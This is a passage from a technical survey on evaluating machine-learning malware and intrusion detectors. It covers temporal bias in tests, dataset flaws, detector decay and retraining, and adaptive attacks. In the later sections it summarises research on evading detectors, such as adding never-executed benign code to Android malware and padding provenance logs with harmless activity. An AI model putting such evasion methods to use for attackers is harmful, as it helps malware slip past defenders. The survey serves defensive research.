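Malware authors reuse their work by changing a few details of a malicious app, repackaging it and releasing it under another name, so one family can have hundreds of near-copies. This affects a very common test called tenfold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the files, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Almost every family in the test part will then also have members in the training data. When a new family appears, a detector in service has no earlier members to learn from, because its training data all date from before.

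Some of the relatives are practically identical. Hossain and colleagues compared apps by their function call graphs, which record which parts of a program call which others. They treated two apps as duplicates if six measurements of their graphs matched exactly and the apps had the same malware type and family. Their collection held about 50,000 apps before this step and 10,057 in its final form. Repackaged copies circulate in the real world, so a test can fairly include them if they appeared after the originals, but shuffling the apps ignores that order.

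Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much shuffling raises detectors' scores. They sampled 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They rebuilt DREBIN from its published description and ran another detector, MaMaDroid, with its developers' code. MaMaDroid describes an app by how likely one type of system function is to call another, and classifies it with a random forest. In the realistic test, both detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table also gives scores from two other flawed designs, and from the same four tests on data that were 90% malware.

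| Test design | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

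With 10% malware, roughly the share estimated in surveys of Android apps, the realistic order lowered DREBIN's F1 score by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half.

The loss nearly disappears in the two right-hand columns. On data that are 90% malware, a program that flags every app has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.95. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 for the realistic order are therefore about what such a program would get without examining the apps. At 10% malware, it would score 0.18.

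The share of malware in the training data also contributes to this. Training mostly on malware moves a detector's boundary towards the benign apps, so it flags many more apps. This raises its score on a test set that is mostly malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors on data with 10% malware and tested them on data with 90%, DREBIN scored only 0.62 and MaMaDroid 0.33. MaMaDroid's published result of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware.

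From these experiments Pendlebury and colleagues derived three constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Every training app is strictly older than every test app | Learning from relatives of the test malware that did not exist yet |
| Matching periods | In each test period, for instance each month, benign and malicious apps come from the same span of time | Telling the classes apart by age, for example because the malware predates a new system function |
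| Realistic mixture | The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in the world | Inflated precision |

Malware and benign software in the training data should also come from the same periods, because a detector can learn the age difference there even if the test data has none. Researchers may tune the proportion of malware in the training data, using earlier data, so that the detector finds more malware or raises fewer false alarms.

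The realistic mixture is the hardest of these to satisfy, because nobody knows the true share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. By the precision formula, a detector with 80% precision at 10% malware would have about 70% at 6% and 89% at 18.8%. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from five years, warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark. They also tested detectors of malicious Windows programs and PDF documents and found less change over time, so the size of the Android losses does not carry over to every kind of file.

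### One number for two years

Splitting by date produces a series of scores, one for each month, and a series is awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a summary, the Area Under Time (AUT). If f(k) is the detector's score in month k, and the test lasts N months, then

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2.

Each term is the average of the scores for two neighbouring months, and dividing the sum by the number of terms keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months. The neighbouring pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45. These add up to 1.85, and dividing by 3 gives 0.617. A plain average would be 0.625. The results differ because averaging in pairs counts the first and last months half as much as the others.

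Any other score that researchers can compute monthly, such as precision or recall, can replace F1. But the summary does not show whether the scores rose or fell. A detector that improved from 0.4 to 0.9 over the same four months would also get 0.617, so the monthly scores are still worth reporting.

Over 24 months, a neural network that used DREBIN's features had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN had 0.58 and MaMaDroid had 0.32. MaMaDroid had come first in the published ranking. Cross-validation with a realistic mixture would have scored DREBIN and the neural network about the same. When the data were split by date, DREBIN did better for the first few months and the neural network did better after that, so the better choice depends on how soon the team can retrain.

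### Two datasets that follow the rules and still disagree

By the time Chow and colleagues studied the problem, researchers had built several datasets that met all three constraints. Two of them, APIGraph and Transcendent, had appeared in papers at leading security conferences. The two datasets overlap from 2014 to 2018, and both have about 250,000 apps from that period. If the constraints were sufficient, a detector should score about the same on both.

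Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on each year in turn, tested them on the following year, and computed the AUT of the F1 score. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the four results.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network, same features) | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
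| RAMDA | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| HCC | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

Every detector did 16 to 20 points better on APIGraph. The malware in the two datasets also aged differently. In Transcendent, new families steadily replaced those seen in 2014, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. The family names come from antivirus products and have the weaknesses described above, but random naming errors are unlikely to produce a trend in only one dataset. Chow and colleagues traced the disagreement to five choices that the constraints leave open.

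An experiment can follow the rule about order in time and still have the apps in the wrong order, because the dates it relies on can be misleading. Transcendent sorts apps by build date, which does not show when malware was in circulation, because old malware keeps coming back. Chow and colleagues applied Transcendent's sampling recipe for 2014–2018 to the archive as it stood in 2025 and to a reconstruction of the archive as it stood in 2019. The two samples contained different mixtures of malware families for 2017 and 2018. APIGraph uses the date of first submission to VirusTotal, which is a poor guide to when an app was on sale. For 430,000 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, the submission dates bore little relation to the upload dates. For malware from 2023, they matched the upload dates no better than randomly chosen later dates would have. AndroZoo's crawl dates were closer but still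 unreliable. Chow and colleagues recommend using the market's own upload date.

The choice of training and test years also matters. DREBIN and MalScan had the following results on Transcendent in each of the four tests.

| Detector | 2014 → 2015 | 2015 → 2016 | 2016 → 2017 | 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

MalScan would rank ahead of DREBIN if a paper reported only the last column, but far behind if it reported any other column. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". The table of averages uses their remedy, Average AUT, which repeats the test over successive periods and reports the mean and standard deviation.

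Detectors may well score higher on APIGraph because its benign apps and malware came mostly from different sources. Nearly all its benign apps were on Google Play, but only 10% of its malware was, and 82% of the malware came from VirusShare. Detectors trained on APIGraph also had low and steady false-positive rates, as expected if they had learned to recognise Google Play apps. On Transcendent, where about half the malware came from Google Play, false-positive rates were much more erratic.

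The malware in a collection depends on how many antivirus products must flag an app before it is included. APIGraph required at least 15 and Transcendent required four. An app that 15 products recognise is likely to be an easy case. Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with lower thresholds and measured HCC's AUT. With a threshold of four it was 0.83, practically the same as the original 0.84. With a threshold of two it fell to 0.77, and to 0.68 over the last 18 months. On Transcendent the threshold made no significant difference. They recommend a threshold of two, the lowest that earlier work had found to be stable, because it excludes the fewest apps. However, it makes the labels less certain, and every test still leaves out the many apps that only one product flags.

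The last choice is the size of the sample, and Chow and colleagues found no justification for it in any dataset they examined. They tried three ways of setting it for Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. An existing statistical method that ignores whether apps are malicious gave a sample of 26,947 apps, of which only 206 were malware. The detectors learned almost nothing from so few malware samples, with Average AUTs between 0.01 and 0.11. Sampling malware and benign apps separately gave 19,645 malicious and 26,946 benign apps, and scores between 0.55 and 0.61. Raising the number of benign apps to 176,805, so that malware made up 10%, lowered the scores to between 0.27 and 0.46. The highest score was from HCC, which had averaged 0.91 on APIGraph.

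Chow and colleagues used this last method to build a dataset they published as HYPERCUBE. They acknowledge that a lower score does not prove that a dataset is more realistic. The years, the market and the antivirus threshold all changed along with the sampling, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.46 has no single cause. They also did not work out how much each of the five choices contributes to the gap between APIGraph and Transcendent. Lowering APIGraph's threshold to four, the value used in Transcendent, accounts for almost none of that gap.

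Their own figures also raise doubts about the 10%. The recipe that ignored labels drew apps from Google Play more or less as they came, and under 1% of them were malicious. If that is the true share on Google Play, a detector with 80% precision on a 10% mixture would have about 22% precision there. Chow and colleagues kept the 10% because they had no better estimate and wanted results to stay comparable, and they say the real share should come from industry data.

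They read 527 papers on Android malware detection to find out how common these choices are, and identified 42 datasets. They checked each dataset against their recommendations for the five choices. Forty of the 42 (95%) broke at least three recommendations. For 33 datasets, nobody had considered which type of date to use, and more than half of the datasets mixed apps from different sources. Researchers had tested on more than one division by date in only seven cases.

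The standard is demanding, because some of the advice is new. Nobody could have followed a recommendation to report Average AUT before it existed, and competent researchers disagree about the threshold of two. The two datasets that met three recommendations, Transcendent and the one from *TESSERACT*, both come from teams that share members with the survey's team. But mixing sources is an old and well-documented mistake, and the swapped-market experiment shows that it alone can raise an F1 score from 0.08 to 0.90.

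## What happens to a detector after it leaves the laboratory?

Training a detector on old apps and testing it on new ones measures how it ages. A detector in service may also run somewhere other than where its training data came from, which can harm its performance from the first day, whereas ageing usually builds up over months. nPrintML, trained on data from a staged network, missed most of the attacks on a university campus. Retraining on newer recordings from the same laboratory helps an ageing detector but does little for one that fails because its training data came from a laboratory.

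Change over time also takes two forms. If a company adopts a new video-call program, its traffic looks different but is still harmless. If intruders start using a remote-support tool that only the IT department used before, the traffic looks the same but may now be part of an attack. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in what the inputs mean "concept drift". Malware researchers mostly use "concept drift" for both. A program can detect a change in the inputs by comparing this month's with last year's, without knowing which were malicious, but detecting a change in meaning takes fresh labels.

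### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning did so well at recommending products and reading printed characters but was rarely used in deployed intrusion detectors. They thought intrusion detection was a different kind of task.

Learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, but researchers wanted intrusion detectors to find previously unseen attacks. The usual approach was to train on normal activity and flag everything else. That works only in a "closed world", where the examples cover everything normal. Real traffic is too varied for this, because its volume and mix of applications change widely even on one network, so unusual traffic is common and mostly harmless.

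Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation loses a shop little, and a spam filter can let some spam through to protect genuine mail. With an intrusion detector, each false alarm takes an analyst's time and one missed attack can do serious damage. Even when the detector correctly reports something unusual, the analyst must still work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap, and El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, still count it among the basic limits of detectors that judge one flow at a time.

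Sommer and Paxson's argument applies most directly to detectors trained only on normal activity, such as Kitsune and most of those that use provenance graphs. A detector trained on labelled attacks avoids the closed-world assumption but needs future attacks to resemble past ones. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-understood threats and to find out what a detector was responding to, rather than to reject machine learning. They had no long-term measurements of how detectors decay, and such data have become available only gradually.

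### How fast detectors decay

The longest record is for Android. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and labelled about 37% of them as malware. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each year to test them on data that had not drifted. The table shows the results for boosted decision trees.

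| Test period | F1 score | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

The detector missed more and more malware while its false alarms stayed rare, so a team that judged it only by its alarms would have seen nothing wrong.

The yearly scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022 and fell again in 2024. The reported spread implies an F1 score of roughly 0.9 for 2016 and 0.3 for 2017, both far from the average of 0.59.

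Unstable labels may account for some of the detector's collapse in 2017 and 2018, its worst years. When Haque and colleagues looked up the malware again on VirusTotal, 24% of the 2017 samples and 19% of the 2018 samples had lost more than half of their antivirus detections, compared with under 3% for 2016 and about 1% for 2019. Haque and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to changes in the apps, because their results varied little with the number of antivirus detections behind each malware label. But that test does not account for detections that were later withdrawn.

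The collection also has few malicious apps from its last years, with 46,355 for 2020 but only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. The average for 2018–2025 gives each year equal weight. With so little malware, F1 would be low for 2025 even if the detector had not aged. The fall in recall is better evidence of aging, because recall does not depend on the proportion of apps that are malicious.

In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) used network traffic recorded on a single link between Japan and the United States, so the date changed but the location did not. They took about 3 million flows each from January 2011, 2016 and 2021 and tested every model on 2021 traffic. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

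| Training data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| January 2011 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

A random forest trained on 2016 traffic scored 0.55, worse than one trained on traffic from five years earlier. (The paper's text says 2021 instead of 2016, but that must be an error, since the forest trained on 2021 data scored 0.90.) The age of the training data therefore does not by itself predict how much performance drops. The neural network lost less performance, but three Januaries of data from one link are too little evidence to recommend neural networks in general.

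The labels are a serious weakness of the experiment. Nobody checked the flows by hand. Instead, a program combined alarms from four statistical anomaly detectors, each run with three settings. Schraven and colleagues counted every flow with any label as an anomaly, even if the program had rejected the alarm. Their published scores imply that about 74% of the 2021 flows counted as anomalies. At that rate, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.89 for the random forest. The experiment shows that a model gets worse over time at imitating these older detectors, which is weaker evidence about how well it catches attacks.

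Windows files changed much less over a shorter period. The EMBER2024 model still caught 94% of the malware from the 12 weeks after its training data ended, and Joyce and colleagues describe their features as resistant to drift over such short periods. Most of that malware came from families the model had already seen. Identified new families, those with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set, supplied 2,709 of 303,000 malicious test files, or under 1%, so missing them all would barely have changed the overall detection rate. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a faster decline on Android, where Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

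### From the sandbox to customers' machines

Some malware detectors judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as the files it creates and the processes it starts. Researchers usually record this behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. An antivirus product on a customer's machine has to judge programs by what they do on that machine, because sending each one to a sandbox first would take too long.

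In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured the difference with logs of about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs, which an antivirus company had recorded on customers' Windows machines in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. They also gathered logs of programs from the same era, recorded in two commercial sandboxes. They trained three types of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for the type that did best on customers' machines.

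| Trained on | Tested on | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox A | Sandbox A | 95% |
| Sandbox A | Sandbox B | 70% |
| Sandbox B | Sandbox A | 49% |
| Either sandbox | Customers' machines | 17% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | 49% |

At 17% recall, the detector would have caught about 70 of the 400 or so malicious programs in the test and raised about 80 false alarms. The training and test programs were only months apart, and performance dropped immediately, so ageing can explain little of the drop.

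Part of the gap comes from which programs reach the detector. An antivirus product first checks files with blocklists, signatures and models that don't run them, so the behavioural detector receives only the hard cases that these checks could not settle. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of programs in the sandbox test to reflect this, recall fell from 95% to about 60%, even though the machines were the same.

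Differences between the logs account for much of the rest. Related malware leaves almost identical logs in a sandbox but varied ones on customers' machines. Some malware also stops when it recognises a sandbox, which leaves a very short log. The detectors therefore learned to treat short logs as a sign of malware, which fails on customers' machines. Training a network to give the same answer for different logs of the same program, along with changing the training mix or labels, raised recall from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on sandbox data and from 49% to 52% for those trained on customers' data.

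Even these low scores are somewhat too high. The customers' data contained too little malware for a separate validation set, so Kaya and colleagues picked the 20 versions of each model with the highest test scores and averaged those scores. The data are also from 2018, and antivirus products have changed since. The researchers knew of no other dataset that allowed the comparison at this scale, because antivirus companies rarely share their customers' logs.

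### Retraining and active learning

The simplest remedy for an ageing detector is to retrain it on recent data. In the backbone traffic, training on the same month as the test raised the random forest's score from 0.61 to 0.90, but this took about 2.4 million labelled flows. Adding older data did not always help. Schraven and colleagues improved their neural network slightly by combining samples from neighbouring periods, but made it worse by training on all three periods.

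A team also has to decide when to retrain. Soukup and colleagues measure how far each feature's values have moved from those in a reference window, and multiply each shift by the importance of that feature to the model. The drift score is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is the shift in feature i and wᵢ its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. A large change in a feature that the model ignores therefore barely counts. When S exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the oldest training examples with new ones and retrains. Over a year of traffic from an internet provider, this model clearly outperformed one that was never updated. The task was to identify which service each connection belonged to, so the traffic drifted without any attackers trying to hide.

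The new examples still need labels, but active learning reduces the number required. At the end of each month, the detector scores the month's files and selects those with the least certain classifications, usually the ones closest to its threshold, because labelling them is likely to improve it most. An analyst labels these files, and the detector is retrained with them.

### Rejection and learned policies

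With rejection, the detector passes unfamiliar or uncertain items to a person instead of classifying them. Researchers then score it only on the items it classified. This avoids the detector's worst guesses, but somebody has to examine every rejected item.

Rejection works poorly when the change is large. Kaya and colleagues set a rule that rejected 15% of the logs in the sandbox test. On customers' machines, the same rule rejected 68% of the malware and 46% of the benign programs, and recall on the rest rose only to 26%. Haque and colleagues found that CADE, whose network results depended partly on timestamps, also struggled with apps from a longer period. Its F1 score was 0.89 on APIGraph and 0.44 on LAMDA, which covers the longer period and where it flagged 17% of the benign apps.

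*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) combines classification, rejection and active learning in one policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. The policy labels each app benign or malware, or rejects it. Right labels bring a reward and wrong ones a penalty, and both are about ten times larger for malware, which makes up a tenth of the apps. Both also grow for later apps, so the policy puts more weight on recent behaviour. Rejecting an app the policy would have misjudged brings a small reward, while rejecting one it would have judged correctly brings a penalty a hundred times as large.

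The researchers first tested a version without its own "reject" action, using the standard monthly selection of uncertain apps for labelling and rejection. They trained on the first year of each of two Android datasets and tested on the later years. The table gives the area under time (AUT) of the F1 score, using DREBIN's features. "Best other" is the highest score among three conventionally trained detectors.

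| Labels a month | Rejections a month | DRMD, 2021–2023 | Best other, 2021–2023 | DRMD, 2014–2018 | Best other, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Labelling 50 apps a month, about 1% of the total, raised DRMD's score by 11 points on the newer data and 13 on the older. Another 350 labels a month added only five points on the newer data and two on the older. With 400 labels a month on the older data, a conventional detector beat DRMD by eight points, so the more elaborate method has an advantage mainly when labels are scarce or the detector can decline to classify an app.

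On the newer data, rejecting 400 apps a month without retraining did about as well as retraining with 50 labels, but on the older data it did much worse. The policy also makes little sense, because a person who has examined 400 rejected apps has in effect labelled them.

The full version of DRMD therefore retrains on the apps it rejects. With DREBIN's features, this made it too reluctant to reject apps. At one setting it rejected only seven or eight a month, too few to learn from, and scored 0.63 on the newer data and 0.59 on the older. Adding more labelled apps, to bring the total to 400 a month, raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.74.

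These budgets look small because the datasets are small. Both contain about 4,400 apps a month, so 400 rejections are 9%. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day are submitted to Google Play and that an average company can manually review about 80 a day. Rejecting 9% of 10,000 apps would mean 900 reviews a day. Active learning scales better, since a team can label a fixed number of apps however many arrive.

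### How tests of the remedies mislead

In most of these experiments, the detector receives each label as soon as it needs it. *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics* (Diamantopoulos, Natsos and Symeonidis, 2026) gives the clearest example. Its model reads snapshots of a computer's processor, memory and network use, predicts whether the computer is infected, and then trains on the correct answer before seeing the next snapshot. With about 78% accuracy, it beat a model trained once on the first year of data.

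The data come from 104 malware samples, each run for an hour with a snapshot every ten seconds. If snapshots from one run follow each other, as the description suggests, the model is trained on a machine labelled as infected and then tested on the same infection ten seconds later. In practice, a team that knew the machine was infected after the first snapshot would no longer need the detector. Diamantopoulos and colleagues also tested their model with labels for only some of the malware, which is more realistic, but those labels still arrived immediately.

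Reliable labels can take months. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues labelled each file using antivirus results retrieved at least 90 days after the file first appeared. The training data end on 21 September 2024 and the test period ends 84 days later, on 14 December, so the labels for the newest training files were not final until the test period was over. A team that waited as long for its labels could have trained only on files up to late June when the test period began. Its detector would have faced files three to six months newer than its training data, compared with less than three months in the published test.

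The best result on customers' machines, 49% recall, also relies partly on hindsight. Kaya and colleagues tried to use only training labels that existed before April 2018, but found such labels for just 24% of the programs from customers' machines. In the DRMD experiments, the simulated analyst is never wrong or late, because the answers come from the labels in the finished dataset. The experiments also include no files designed to corrupt the retraining.

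Choosing the threshold on later data hides another part of the decay. "Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" usually means that researchers found the threshold on the test set. A team deploying the detector has to set it beforehand, and a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the laboratory may give 0.1% or 10% in use. On APIGraph, the boosted trees that Haque and colleagues trained on apps from 2012 still ranked apps from 2015–2018 well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, but at their fixed threshold they missed 45% of the malware. A better threshold could have caught some of it, though finding one would have required labelled recent apps.

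Alharbi and Syed set out a stricter protocol for EMBER2024 before running any tests. They set the detection threshold on validation files older than the test files, so that the detector catches 95% of the malware, and never adjust it. They also compare drift alarms with simply retraining when performance drops, counting how many weeks each method takes to react at the same false-alarm rate. A drop in performance can only be measured once the files are labelled, so a fair comparison has to include the wait for labels.

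A model's design can also let in information from the future. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that some neural networks read a sequence of flows in both directions, so later flows affect how earlier ones are classified. Such a network can analyse recorded traffic but cannot raise an alarm as the traffic arrives.

A remedy can look better or worse depending on the year the test begins. McFadden and colleagues started each dataset only at its first year and trained once for each setting. Without labels or rejections, DRMD was five points ahead on the data that start in 2014 and four points behind on those that start in 2021. In LAMDA, a test that stopped in 2018 would have suggested that old detectors never recover, while one that covered only 2019 to 2022 would have made retraining look less urgent than it was in 2017. Average AUT repeats a test over successive periods and would show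 how much of a remedy's advantage is luck, but each new start needs its own labels and training runs.

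## What changes when the attacker adapts to the detector?

Software and network traffic change over the years even when nobody is trying to evade a detector, but an adaptive adversary changes an attack in response to the detector and can keep changing it until the alarms stop. A fixed test set cannot measure this, because it contains only attacks recorded before anyone could respond to the detector under test. Even the 6,315 EMBER2024 files that every antivirus product at first missed were not built to evade the model that Joyce and colleagues tested.

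### Recall when the attacker can try again

Let D(x) equal 1 if the detector flags item x and 0 if it does not. For n recorded attacks, x₁ to xₙ, ordinary recall is

recall = (1/n) × the sum, for i from 1 to n, of D(xᵢ).

An adaptive adversary who starts from attack xᵢ may also try Q variants of it, vᵢ₁ to vᵢQ. Each must belong to V(xᵢ), the set of variants that the test permits, and the attacker may choose each one after seeing the response to the last. Q is the query budget. Then

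adaptive recall = (1/n) × the sum, for i from 1 to n, of min[D(xᵢ), D(vᵢ₁), …, D(vᵢQ)].

The minimum is 1 only if the detector flags the original and every variant, so an attack counts as missed if any one of them evades detection. Adaptive recall can therefore never exceed ordinary recall, and it can never rise as Q grows.

Suppose a detector flags nine of ten recorded attacks, and the attacker then tries variants of those nine. One attack gets through on the first try, three more within ten tries, and another three within 100. No permitted variant of the other two ever gets through.

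| Variants allowed per attack | Attacks still caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |

A published recall of 0.9 is compatible with any of these rows.

An attacker who can try many variants is likely to get past even a very good detector. If one variant in 100 gets past and the tries are independent, the chance that the detector flags all Q variants is 0.99^Q, which is 90% for ten tries, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. Real variants resemble one another, so blind guessing usually does worse, while an attacker who learns from each response may do better. But on the same assumptions, the attacker sets off an average of 99 alarms before the first success.

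Measured recall depends on how well researchers search for variants that evade the detector. If they find none for xᵢ, one may still exist in V(xᵢ), so the measured recall is an upper limit on recall against a more capable attacker. Only searching all of V(xᵢ) would rule this out, and that is rarely feasible.

### The threat model

A figure for adaptive recall is meaningless without the threat model, which is the set of rules the attacker had to follow. The threat model has four parts, and researchers can be generous or strict about each.

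| Part | Generous to the attacker | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The trained model, its features and its training data | Not even the type of detector |
| Responses | The exact score of every variant | None, or only the defenders' visible reaction |
| Tries | Unlimited, on a private copy | One live attempt |
| Permitted changes | Any feature, by any amount | Only changes that leave the attack working |

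An attacker with full ("white-box") access to the detector can compute gradients, which show how much the score would move if each input changed slightly. An attacker who sees only the scores can change one thing at a time and keep whatever lowers the score. This search is slower than using gradients, and it is slower still when the attacker sees only the detector's verdicts.

The number of tries matters less if the attacker has a copy of the detector. Someone who buys the product, or trains a similar model on public data, can fail thousands of times without alerting the target. A test that counts only live queries therefore suits a detector that attackers cannot obtain or imitate.

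### Altered numbers and working programs

Detectors work on numbers computed from a file or connection. Researchers can therefore attack a detector by editing those numbers directly, which is far easier than editing a real program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call editing the numbers a feature-space attack and editing the program a problem-space attack. It is hard to turn edited numbers back into a program because many programs can produce the same list of numbers, and some lists correspond to no program.

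They set out four things that the designer of a problem-space attack must specify:

- which changes the attacker can make, for instance adding code but not removing it
- how to check that the altered object still does its job
- whether it would look normal to a person who inspected it
- whether it survives routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that nothing uses

Earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed one of these requirements. One attack added entries to an app's list of declared permissions, but a defender could remove them by looking for permissions the app never used. Another attack broke most of the apps it altered.

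Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on DREBIN, the Android detector whose performance fell when Pendlebury and colleagues tested it on later apps. DREBIN adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. The attack copies code from harmless apps into the malware but never runs it, so the malware behaves as before. Along with a useful feature, each piece of code brings unwanted ones, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.2, and each borrowed piece contains a feature worth −0.8 and others worth 0.3 in total. Each piece lowers the score by 0.5, so the app needs three to get below zero. An attack that edited only the app's list of features would have counted 0.8 for each piece and stopped after two.

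The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues split the apps at random, rather than by date as is usually advised, so that they could separate the effect of their attack from ordinary drift. DREBIN flagged 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, a recall of 0.90. Every flagged app that the attack tool could process then evaded DREBIN. The attack was equally successful against a hardened version of DREBIN, which limits the weight of any single feature so that an attacker has to change more features. The hardened version had flagged only 4,108 of the malicious test apps before the attack, so it lowered ordinary recall by about 20 points without stopping this attack.

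Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the code-copying tool crashed. The researchers checked that altered apps installed and started, but did not test every function. The result also applies only to detectors that read a program without running it, because code that never runs cannot influence a detector that watches behaviour, such as those Kaya and colleagues tested on customers' machines.

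One defence is a detector in which additional features can only raise the malware score. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test of it on Windows malware, where detection fell by 13% on average and false positives were high. They also suspect that an attacker could instead add a little malicious code to a harmless app.

Many impossible flows are easy to identify in altered network traffic, because many flow features are arithmetic combinations of others. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, checked eight such identities after altering attack flows. Depending on the method, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke them, so no sequence of packets could have produced those flows. Flood used mathematical verification to find a detector's mistakes, then turned them into traffic that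 a machine could send. This improved on standard attacks in some cases. His fixed change to UNSW-NB15 flows beat AJSMA without any knowledge of the detector, so a realistic attack need not be elaborate.

### Mimicry in system logs

Hiding an attack among normal activity is an old technique. Early host detectors learned the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system. Researchers showed that an attacker could pad an attack with harmless requests until its sequences looked normal. In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues asked in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* whether detectors that use provenance graphs had solved this problem.

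They analysed five detectors, most of which give a verdict on a whole graph or a large part of it, and designed ways to add harmless activity that exploited how each one summarises the graph, without changing the attack itself. One of the two datasets, published with the detector StreamSpot, consists of one browser attack recorded 100 times. The other is a single intrusion from the Theia recording. All the attacks evaded the detectors they targeted, so the useful measure is how much activity the attacker had to add.

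| Detector | Events added, StreamSpot data | Events added, Theia |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The 80,000 events are less than 2% of the activity in the Theia recording, so counting events would not reveal them. In the StreamSpot data, an ordinary recording has about 295,000 events and an attack about 28,000, and the padding brought the attack up to roughly normal size. ProvDetector was easiest to fool because it summarises a recording by 20 unusual paths through the graph, however long the recording is.

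A combination of these methods also got past StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector when all three ran together. By contrast, a general-purpose attack program that learns by trial and error ran against StreamSpot for seven days without success. If that had been the only test, StreamSpot would have looked robust. The two datasets contain so few distinct attacks that the 100% is weak evidence about how often mimicry would work in general, but it is enough to refute a claim that these detectors resist it.

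Later detectors judge each process or file separately, which makes it harder to dilute an attack. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban attacked four of these detectors in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*. For each malicious item in the graph, their method finds a harmless item of the same kind that the detector represents similarly, and copies its activity. In the main experiment, the attacker has the model and can check each attempt. The table gives average recall before and after the attack.

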